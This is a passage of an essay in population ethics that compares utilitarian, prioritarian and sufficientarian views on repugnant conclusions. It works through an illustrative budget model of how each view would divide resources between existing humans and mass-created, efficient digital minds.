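| View | Can enough minds at 1 be a better addition than 10 billion people at 100? | Conditions the view breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total prioritarianism | Yes, if there are more than about 105 billion | None |
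| Prioritarianism with a critical level of 10 | No | Both sign conditions |
| Shortfalls only, θ = 10 | No | Aggregation and both sign conditions |
| Absolute priority, θ = 0 and a critical level of 10 | No | Aggregation and the first sign condition |

The last three views avoid the repugnant conclusion because, on each of them, minds at welfare level 1 never make an outcome better and the people at level 100 don't make it worse.

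Absolute priority alone isn't enough to escape, since the version that measures welfare from the neutral level still leads to the repugnant conclusion.

Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, say their result also covers critical-level views. But they add in a note that this requires renumbering welfare so that the critical level becomes zero. "Barely positive" then means barely above the critical level, so the result is the milder conclusion about minds at 11.

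The views that avoid these repugnant conclusions have to break the first sign condition, which is hard to give up. All three rank a single mind at welfare level 1 above 14 minds at level 9, although the 14 are better off and more numerous. Spears and Budolfson think that choosing fewer lives at a lower level is surely at least as repugnant as Parfit's case. A defender of these views can answer that creating neither group is best, but critical-level theorists defend the sadistic conclusion in the same way, and that defence is unsatisfying.

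### Tiny gains for minds that already exist

Spears and Budolfson have a second result, intended to cover the views that avoid the first. In their extended very repugnant conclusion, the benefits that outweigh the miserable lives can be tiny gains for existing individuals rather than new lives. They prove that every view they know of in population economics implies this conclusion.

For example, suppose an operator is about to create one mind with welfare 100. It could instead create one mind with welfare −50, and doing so would give each of many existing minds another 0.01 units. If a good year is worth one unit, that gain is less than four days of good life. The table shows roughly how many existing minds would have to gain for the second option to be better.

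| View | Existing minds at −1 | Existing minds at 9 | Existing minds at 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total utilitarianism | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Total prioritarianism | 134,000 | 365,000 | 3.3 billion |
| Prioritarianism with a critical level of 10 | 134,000 | 365,000 | 3.3 billion |
| Shortfalls only, θ = 10 | 134,000 | 364,000 | No number |
| Absolute priority, θ = 0 and a critical level of 10 | 133,000 | No number | No number |

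None of the views completely avoids repugnant conclusions, but they differ a lot in whose tiny gains can justify creating a miserable mind. Because total prioritarians give priority to the worse off, they are far more reluctant than total utilitarians to create a miserable mind to benefit minds that are already happy. The two sufficientarian views never allow this.

Ajantaival (2022), in *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant*, makes a similar point in defence of views that count only bad things, such as suffering. These views may justify creating some terrible lives to relieve milder suffering in a vast number of others, but never to add pleasure to lives that contain no suffering. He concludes that their version of the conclusion is less repugnant. His defence fits a threshold at neutral better than it fits the shortfall view, which also favours raising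 a contented mind from 9 to 10, even though this relieves no suffering.

Ajantaival also thinks that failing to create happy lives is no loss in itself, provided those lives would never affect anyone else. Many people will disagree, and will consider it a large defect in a view if it implies that an empty world is as good as a flourishing one. His comparison leaves this out.

The extended conclusion is also less relevant to the argument for leaving resources with humans. Both of the operator's options create one mind, so the example is about adding up small benefits, a familiar difficulty in populations of fixed size. A critical-level prioritarian can accept this result and still say that creating minds at welfare level 1 makes the world worse.

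### Views on which extra lives matter less and less

Variable-value views are a compromise between total and average utilitarianism. On these views, adding a good life to a small population improves it a lot, but further lives at the same level add less and less, and their combined contribution has a limit. So no number of minds at welfare level 1 can be better than a large enough population of excellent lives.

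In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) test how much protection this gives in practice. They assume that adding someone who is very well off by today's standards, such as a professor in a rich country, doesn't make the world worse. They place this person at the 97.5th percentile of lifetime welfare. They also assume that humanity has a long and prosperous future, so that average welfare across all of history is higher than the professor's.

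Adding the professor therefore lowers the average slightly. On a variable-value view, an outcome's value is average welfare multiplied by f(N), where N is the number of people who ever live and f flattens as N grows. If the addition is not to make things worse, the rise in f must make up for the fall in the average, so f must still be rising quite steeply at an enormous N. Since f flattens as N grows, it must be at least as steep at every smaller N, so its value for 10 billion people is only a small fraction of its value for 10 trillion.

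The table assumes that 10 trillion people will ever live. It compares 10 trillion lives at any low positive level with 10 billion better ones.

| Average welfare, as a multiple of the added person's | How many times better the 10 billion lives can be and still rank lower |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 91 |

Spears and Stefánsson give these results as 2, 10 and 100, which is slightly more than their inequality guarantees. They also work through two views. For the first, where f(N) is a power of N, they assume 2 trillion people with an average welfare three times the professor's. This view then ranks about 32 million people at 0.1 above 1,000 people at 100, whereas a total utilitarian would require just over a million at 0.1. The second view gives each person slightly less weight than the person ranked just below them in welfare. Calibrated in a similar way, it ranks about 1.03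 million people at 0.01 above 100 people at 100, which is close to the number a total utilitarian would require.

The assumption of prosperity matters a great deal for digital minds because, if most future minds have low welfare, the average could be below the professor's level. Adding the professor would then raise the average, and the calibration would put no limit on f. The result is therefore more damaging to variable-value views in a future of flourishing minds than in the future predicted in the argument for leaving resources with humans. It doesn't apply to total or critical-level prioritarianism, because both are separable.

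### Whether a theory has to avoid the conclusion

Budolfson and Spears infer that the repugnant conclusion can't count against any theory, since no plausible theory avoids it. Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 co-authors, mostly philosophers and economists, take a more cautious position in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021). They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, that the impossibility proofs are no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They don't endorse the conclusion, and they leave open whether avoiding it is an advantage.

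They disagree about the reasons. Some distrust the intuition, partly because intuitions about very large numbers may be unreliable, and partly because people may imagine themselves as members of whichever population they are judging, which favours the happier one. Some think that "a life worth living" has no clear meaning until we know which theory is right.

The signatures on the statement don't show that its reasons are good, and critics have answers to several of them. In response to the worry about large numbers, Stroppa argues that we don't need to picture a trillion lives to understand the claim that no number of them would be enough. Even if every theory has some repugnant implication, some of these implications may be worse than others. Total prioritarians can cite the statement to argue that the repugnant conclusion doesn't disqualify their view, but they still have to explain why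 their view reaches it with less total welfare than total utilitarianism does.

Another reason to set the repugnant conclusion aside is that the huge population it describes may never be a real option, so theories that disagree about it could agree in practice. This is plausible for humans. Budolfson and Spears note that even if birth and death rates had moved to replacement levels immediately, which no policy could achieve, the population in 2050 would be about 9 billion instead of 10 billion. Digital populations could grow much faster, so it is harder to dismiss the conclusion as impractical for digital minds.

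### Vast numbers of very small minds

Sebo's "rebugnant conclusion" is that utilitarians should prefer creating a large population of insects to creating a small population of humans if the insects would have more welfare in total, other things being equal. He thinks utilitarians should accept this in theory but might still favour humans in practice for now, because we know little about how to give insects good lives and because humanity's survival could affect how many good lives there are in the far future. These reasons are temporary or instrumental, so they don't guarantee that utilitarians will always favour humans.

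In his AI case, humanity survives long enough to expand beyond Earth. It could build space stations and habitable planets for biological beings, or large solar-powered networks of artificial minds that can feel pleasure. He expects the networks to allow a much larger population and much better outcomes for its members. He doesn't assume that each artificial mind would have less capacity for welfare than a human.

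Sebo also considers beings that probably have no welfare. In what he calls "Pascal's bugging", an astronomical number of microbes, each with a tiny chance of being sentient, outweighs a smaller number of beings that are certainly sentient. Total prioritarianism makes this worse. Suppose each of many programs has a one-in-a-million chance of having a life at welfare 1, and otherwise has no welfare. If we weight the possible scores by their probabilities, about 10.5 million of these programs are worth as much as one human life at 100, compared with 100 million under total utilitarianism.

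People who hold any of the three views that escape the background argument would not create these programs for their own sake. But those who give absolute priority to avoiding even the smallest risk of a shortfall might have to stop running ordinary software, in case some of it is sentient and miserable.

### One enormous beneficiary

Sebo expects that the population with the most welfare would probably consist of either many beings much smaller than humans or a few much larger ones. Stroppa's Monstrous Conclusion is the extreme version of the second case. It holds that for any population, however large and happy, there is a better one consisting of a single individual. This individual resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from resources that utilitarians should give it everyone else's. But in Stroppa's case nobody else exists, so the monster harms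 no one and there is no inequality to object to.

The table shows how much welfare one digital mind would need to outrank 10 billion people at 100.

| View | Welfare the single mind needs |
|---|---:|
| Average utilitarianism | Just over 100 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, level 10 | Just over 900 billion |
| Total utilitarianism | Just over 1,000 billion |
| Total prioritarianism, square root function | Just over 10²² |
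| Total prioritarianism, example function | No amount is enough |

Total prioritarians avoid the conclusion only if g has an upper limit. Giving less weight to welfare at higher levels isn't enough, since the square root does this but has no upper limit.

Parfit doubted that such cases were a fair test, because the monster would need more welfare than the laws of nature allow and we can't imagine its life. Stroppa answers that the crowds in the repugnant conclusion are just as hard to imagine. A digital mind could also grow in ways that no animal can, but if each good year counts as one unit of welfare, it would have to experience more than a trillion good years to satisfy a total utilitarian.

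An upper limit implies what Stroppa calls the Absolute Priority Condition. For any benefit to someone badly off, there is a level of welfare above which no gain, however large, matters as much. On the example function, raising a mind from 1 to 2 is better than giving any amount of welfare to a human at 25. Stroppa argues that anyone who rejects the Monstrous Conclusion must accept something similar. The argument starts with a population that is worse than the monster and improves by one small benefit at a time, while the monster gains an enormous amount at every step. If the population ends up at least as good as any monster, some small benefit must have mattered at least as much as an unlimited gain.

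The same limit pushes total prioritarians towards large numbers of low-welfare minds, because once lives are very good, the only way to make the world much better is to add more lives. On the example function, 11 minds at welfare level 1 outrank even the monster. The square root avoids this limit because better lives keep counting for more, but for the same reason it gives no protection against the monster.

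A critical level stops minds at 1 from benefiting from the limit, but the same problem then arises with minds just above the level. Stroppa also suggests combining a limited priority function with a variable-value view, so that extra welfare and extra lives both count for less and less. The combined view avoids the Monstrous Conclusion and Parfit's original repugnant conclusion. It may also survive the calibration, because a professor at 50 already scores 0.993 on the example function, and the average score can't be much higher than that. But it satisfies Spears and Budolfson's three conditions, so with a large enough background of barely good lives, adding minds at 1 would again be better than adding 10 billion people at 100.

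## Dividing a budget between humans and new digital minds

A planner who refuses to create low-welfare minds could spend the money on creating good lives instead. This is a problem for the last step in the argument for leaving resources with humans, which is that resources not spent on low-welfare minds stay with humans. A small model shows how much difference this makes, but it is only an illustration, with formulas chosen to keep the calculations simple.

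### One budget and a fixed number of humans

A human with resources h has a lifetime welfare of 10 ln h, so one unit of resources gives a human a neutral life, and each doubling adds about 6.9 units of welfare. A digital mind with resources c has a lifetime welfare of 10 ln(kc), where k is its efficiency. At k = 10, a mind gets as much welfare from one unit of resources as a human gets from ten, and k could be far higher if computing is cheap and designers can make minds that are easily pleased. The number of humans is fixed, but the planner can create as many minds as the budget allows, and the budget is large enough for some to be worth creating.

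A total utilitarian planner wants the most welfare from each unit spent on minds, so c should maximise

10 ln(kc) / c

This peaks when ln(kc) = 1, so c = e/k and each new mind has a welfare of 10. Giving each mind less would make its life too poor, and giving it more would spend money on luxuries instead of creating another mind. Zuber (2018), in *Population-adjusted egalitarianism*, calls the underlying condition the Sidgwick–Meade rule. At the best population size, the welfare gained per extra unit of consumption equals the average welfare per unit of consumption.

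Each unit of resources spent on minds now produces 10k/e units of welfare, while one more unit spent on a human produces 10/h. The planner moves resources until the two are equal, at h = e/k.

Total prioritarians use the same method but add up scores. On the example function, a mind's score is 1 − 1/(kc), and the score per unit of resources peaks at c = 2/k, where the mind's welfare is 10 ln 2, or about 6.9. A unit spent on minds then adds k/4 to the total score, and a unit spent on a human adds 1/h². Setting these equal gives each human h = 2/√k. With a critical level of 10, the planner repeats the calculation after subtracting 10 from each new mind's welfare, or g(10) from its score.

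| View | Welfare of each new mind | Humans at k = 1 | Humans at k = 10 | k above which humans fall below neutral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Total utilitarianism | 10 | 10 | −13.0 | 2.7 |
| Total prioritarianism | 6.9 | 6.9 | −4.6 | 4 |
| Utilitarianism, critical level 10 | 20 | 20 | −3.0 | 7.4 |
| Prioritarianism, critical level 10 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 5.4 | 29.6 |

When minds are no more efficient than humans, total prioritarians leave humans worse off than total utilitarians do. They give so much weight to the first units of a new life that creating another mind is worth more to them than keeping a human at 10. This remains true as minds become more efficient, until k reaches e²/4, or about 1.85. Beyond that point, humans are so poor compared with the minds that giving priority to the worse off favours humans.

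Utilitarians then give each human and each mind the same resources, so each mind is 10 ln k units better off than each human. Prioritarians give each human √k times as much as each mind, which halves the gap. Even so, at k = 10 they would lower humans' welfare below the neutral level to create more minds.

### Where the money goes when poor lives are ruled out

Suppose there are 1,000 humans and 10,000 units of resources, and k is 10. If nobody creates any minds, each human has 10 units and a welfare of 23.0.

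| View | Share of the budget that humans get | Minds created |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total utilitarianism | 2.7% | 35,800 |
| Total prioritarianism | 6.3% | 46,800 |
| Utilitarianism, critical level 10 | 7.4% | 12,500 |
| Prioritarianism, critical level 10 | 17.2% | 15,200 |

Total prioritarians create the most digital minds, although they leave humans more than twice as much of the budget as total utilitarians do. They can do both because each mind they create uses less of the budget.

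Planners with a critical level create far fewer minds, none of them with poor lives. But they spend most of the money saved by not creating minds at welfare 1 on minds at 17 or 20, so humans still lose more than four-fifths of the budget to efficient minds with good lives.

In this model, raising the critical level by one unit raises the welfare of both humans and new minds by exactly one unit. For humans to keep the whole budget at k = 10, critical-level prioritarians would need a critical level of about 27.6, and critical-level utilitarians about 36. The humans would then have a welfare of 23, so a critical level high enough to reserve the budget for them would also imply that adding another human like them made the world worse.

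The argument is much stronger if nobody can make good digital minds. Suppose no design can exceed a welfare of 5, perhaps because the minds are tiny or operators always delete them early. Planners with a critical level of 10 would then create none, and humans would keep everything and stay at 23.0. Total utilitarians would leave humans at −11.1 and total prioritarians at −4.3. So the argument depends on a forecast that mass-created minds *couldn't* have high welfare at a reasonable cost, not just that most of them would have low welfare if nobody intervened.

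### Stronger priority

One might hope that a more sharply curved priority function would protect humans better. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Rank-discounted utilitarianism*, study a simpler version of the budget problem in which nobody exists yet and a planner divides a fixed stock of goods among as many people as seems best. Economists call this the genesis problem. For one common family of functions, each person should get

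η^(1/(η−1))

times the consumption that would put them exactly at the critical level. Here η measures how quickly the moral value of extra consumption falls as someone gets richer. Applying the example function to logarithmic welfare gives η = 2, so each mind gets twice the critical amount, as in the model above. Utilitarianism is the limiting case in which η falls to 1 and the multiple rises to e.

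As η grows, the multiple shrinks towards 1, and the best life for a new person falls towards the critical level. Asheim and Zuber use this to show how additive views lead to the repugnant conclusion when the critical level is neutral. The next table applies the same functions to the budget model, again with no critical level above zero.

| η | Welfare of each new mind | Humans at k = 1 | Humans at k = 10 |
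|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (total utilitarianism) | 10 | 10 | −13.0 |
| 2 (the example function) | 6.9 | 6.9 | −4.6 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | −2.2 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 |

Stronger priority keeps humans out of very bad lives when digital minds are efficient, but it does so by bringing everyone close to neutral. With η at 10, the planner creates vast numbers of minds at 2.6 and leaves humans with lives barely worth living.

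Functions that become infinitely steep at some level can guarantee that humans never fall to it. With the square root function, humans stay above neutral however efficient the minds are, though their welfare is only 0.13 at k = 10. Adler and Treich (2016), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, discuss functions of this type and stress that the level of infinite priority, the neutral level and the critical level are three separate choices. They see practical reasons to set the level of infinite priority below neutral, because the functions can't be applied to anyone who falls below that level. A planner who did this would lose the guarantee that humans have lives worth living.

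Adler and Treich also describe a more encouraging parallel, in choices between a poorer present and a richer future. When investment returns are high, utilitarians in their model shift a great deal of consumption to the future. Prioritarians shift less, because the gains would go to people who are already better off. As aversion to inequality grows without limit, the best plan approaches equal consumption in both periods. Priority also narrows the gap between humans and digital minds in the budget model. But Adler and Treich's population is the same size in each period, while the planner in the budget model can also spend money on creating new lives, and priority makes that option more attractive.

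### Larger budgets and better technology

On the four views in the first table, humans gain nothing from a larger budget once the planner has started creating minds. If the budget doubled from 10,000 units to 20,000, total utilitarians would run about 72,600 minds instead of 35,800, and each human would still get 0.27 units.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, treat this pattern as a reasonable requirement because the resource in their model represents the carrying capacity of the environment. They study the choice of population size when everyone shares a single resource equally, and they call a solution homogeneous if doubling the resource doubles the chosen population and leaves each person's share unchanged. They prove that, under weak background conditions, critical-level utilitarian or prioritarian views are the ones that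 satisfy homogeneity. They also note that a higher critical level always means a smaller best population. When a human population already exists, homogeneity means that all growth in the resource goes to newcomers, though the requirement seems harmless for a planner starting from an empty world.

Asheim and Zuber's own proposal avoids this. They rank lives from worst to best and give each life a fixed fraction, slightly below 1, of the weight of the life before it. If that fraction is 0.999, equally good lives can never count for more than 1,000 lives at full weight, however many there are. The best population is smaller than on the corresponding critical-level view, and their formula implies that everyone's share rises as the resource grows, so a richer economy would eventually benefit humans too. The drawback is that the value of creating a mind depends on how many others exist and how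 well off they are. Adding a mediocre life can also make things worse by reducing the weight on better ones.

Nakano and Nishimura (2024), in *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, ask how many generations should share an inheritance. They value each generation at the logarithm of its consumption, with units chosen so that consuming one unit puts a generation at the critical level. In their simplest case, with 150 units and no growth, the best plan is about 55 generations with 2.7 units each. That is e times the critical-level amount, the same multiple that utilitarians choose in the budget model. The best number of generations is finite even though the planner doesn't discount the future.

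Once capital can grow, small differences in technology can greatly change the best plan. In one pair of cases, raising a single production parameter from 0.991 to 0.992 increases the optimal number of generations from 117 to infinity. This should worry anyone who hopes a critical level would keep a digital population small, because whether it does may depend on a growth rate that nobody can predict that accurately.

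Renström and Spataro, in *The Optimum Growth Rate for Population under Critical-Level Utilitarism*, reach a similar result with a model in which the planner chooses the rate of population growth in an economy with capital. Under total utilitarianism, population should always grow as fast as is physically possible. A critical level can produce moderate long-run growth, but only if it lies within a certain range. If it is too low, it doesn't restrain growth at all. Within the range, raising it increases consumption per person and slows population growth, as in the budget model. Better technology lowers consumption per person because the planner uses it to add people faster. A rise in k hurts humans for much the same reason.

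In Renström and Spataro's economy, people also produce things, and any consumption beyond what a person produces counts against creating them. So the planner may even create people whose lives are below neutral if they produce enough more than they consume, just as a sufficientarian might create workers who fall below the threshold.

Productive digital minds benefit humans only if each mind can produce more than its own good life costs. The budget then no longer limits how many minds can be created, because every new mind adds to it. Less productive minds can leave humans worse off. Suppose that k is 10 and each mind produces 0.05 units of resources. Each mind's net cost falls, so a total utilitarian spends more of the budget on creating minds, and human welfare drops from −13.0 to −15.3.

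### Views that guarantee humans a minimum

The sufficientarian view that counts only shortfalls gives a very different result. With a threshold of 10, a human needs e units, or about 2.7, to have enough. Creating a mind can never reduce a human's shortfall in this model, so the planner spends nothing on minds until every human has 2.7 units. This holds for every value of k, so even a mind a million times as efficient as a human has no claim on the budget before it exists.

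In the example with 10,000 units, bringing the 1,000 humans up to the threshold takes about 2,700. On this view, it doesn't matter what happens to the other 7,300. The planner could give them to the humans, which would raise everyone to 23.0, create about 26,800 minds at exactly 10, or leave the money unspent. The risk that some minds would fall below the threshold would make creating them worse than the other two options, but giving the money to the humans would still be no better than leaving it unspent.

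If welfare above the threshold breaks ties, the planner is no longer indifferent, and humans lose most of what they might have kept. If the tie-breaker uses a critical level of 10 and the example function, the planner leaves humans at exactly 10 and spends the remaining 7,300 units on about 13,400 minds at 16.9. Setting the threshold at neutral avoids the sadistic conclusion but lowers the welfare guaranteed to humans to 0. At k = 10, humans would then get the same 5.4 as under critical-level prioritarianism, and the guarantee would affect the allocation only once k exceeded 29.6.

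Humans also fare well under views that focus on whoever is worst off. Zuber considers rankings that multiply the welfare of the worst-off individual by a weight that rises with population size. If the weight is the number of individuals, the planner in the example would give humans and minds the same welfare, about 8.0, and create roughly 34,900 minds. A total utilitarian planner would create 35,800 and leave humans at −13.0. So a planner can create almost as many minds without making humans miserable, as long as the minds are not much better off than the humans.

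This fits what Zuber found in his model, where two generations share a renewable natural resource. When resources are scarce, utilitarians recommend at least as large a population as egalitarians do. In some cases with more resources, the egalitarian population is slightly larger, but the two are usually very close. He concludes that neither view always favours a larger population. A serious defect of his rankings is that adding someone with a terrible life doesn't make the world worse if somebody else's life is already at least as bad. He offers a more complicated version that avoids this.

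### After the minds exist

So far the planner has decided how many minds to create. Shulman and Bostrom separate this from the question of what to do if highly efficient minds already exist, perhaps in great numbers. Suppose k is 10 and a company has started 99,000 minds without asking anyone. A government must divide the 10,000 units between these minds and the 1,000 humans.

| View | Each human's welfare | Each mind's welfare |
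|---|---:|---:|
| Total utilitarianism, with or without a critical level | −23.0 | 0 |
| Total prioritarianism, with or without a critical level | −11.7 | −0.2 |
| Shortfalls only, threshold of 10 | −11.7 | −0.2 |

The critical level no longer has any effect, because the same individuals exist whatever the government does. The allocation changes even more under the shortfall view. Before the company acted, this view guaranteed each human a welfare of 10. Now everyone is below the threshold, the minds' shortfalls count as much as equal human ones, and 97% of the budget goes to the minds.

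A planner who creates only as many minds as the view recommends doesn't have this problem, since the division that was best beforehand is still best afterwards. The problem arises when someone with different aims creates the minds. People who rely on a critical level or a threshold to protect humans therefore need to control what everyone else creates, and a single company could remove that protection by creating more minds than the view recommends.

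The logarithm may make these results look worse than they are, because it treats a life with almost no resources as dreadful. That is reasonable for a starving human but less so for a program that someone can pause. If pausing a mind for good left its lifetime welfare at exactly 0, total prioritarians would be free to choose how many of the 99,000 to run, and humans would be back at −4.6. Shortfall sufficientarians couldn't rely on pausing so easily, because a mind stopped at 0 would still not have enough.

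Ordinary political principles lead to the same difficulty without population ethics. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. If digital minds qualify and can copy themselves, an equal payment has to shrink until humans can't live on it. In the example, an equal payment is 0.1 units each, as total utilitarians recommend. Adjusting payments so that each recipient benefits equally might not help humans either, because the same money might buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human. If the minds can vote, they would also outnumber humans 99 to 1 in any decision about taxes or property.

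Caviola and Saad likewise note that minds with a vastly greater capacity for welfare might have stronger moral claims to resources, because they would get so much more welfare from them. Prioritarians should agree that benefiting more from each unit strengthens a mind's claim, but such a mind also tends to be better off, which weakens the claim. This second effect is why prioritarians leave humans at −11.7 instead of −23.0 in the table.

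Shulman and Bostrom mention an argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar that the prospect of such claims is a reason not to create beings who would have them. The argument makes sense for someone who gives special weight to existing humans, or who holds the shortfall view and expects the new minds to fall short. Total prioritarians can't use it as readily, because they already count the humans' losses when they decide how many minds to create, and in the budget model they still create tens of thousands.

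### Ownership and compromise

The model has a single planner who controls everything, but in reality people own things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ranking outcomes from judging acts, and this distinction leaves room for property rights. Shulman and Bostrom observe that theories with such rights often treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and redistributing other people's as wrong.

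If such property rights are sound, they protect humans much better than a critical level does, whether or not the digital minds exist and however efficient they are. But this protection comes from ownership, so prioritarianism and sufficientarianism add little to it, and a total utilitarian about outcomes could accept the same rights. Ownership also wouldn't protect a human with no savings, and a digital mind with a trust fund would have the same rights as anyone else.

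Special privileges for humans are harder to defend. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing them against the principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They think some privileges could pass. Societies already support minorities with expensive needs, including elderly and disabled people, and would limit reproduction if humans could make a baby every few minutes. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might require them to share one vote with their copies. Such rules apply to both humans and digital minds, but in practice they would mostly restrain digital minds.

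"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" proposes a compromise in which humans get 0.01% of all resources and the rest goes to digital minds that are highly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. It estimates that a total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as the best option. From an ordinary human perspective, it would perhaps be over 90% as good as the best option, because digital minds would make the economy astronomically rich.

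The budget model supports the first figure but not the second. Suppose the budget is 100,000 units per human. A 0.01% share gives each human 10 units and a welfare of 23.0, far above the −13.0 that total utilitarians would choose at k = 10, and lowers total welfare by less than 0.01% compared with their choice. But a human who received all 100,000 units would have a welfare of 115, five times as much. The budget would need to be about 10⁴⁰ units per human for a 0.01% share to give humans 90% of the welfare they could have had.

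The compromise looks much better when measured by prioritarian scores. A human with 10 units scores 0.9, and no amount of wealth could raise that score above 1. Total prioritarians can therefore say that humans in this outcome have most of what matters morally, even though their welfare is a fifth of what it could have been.
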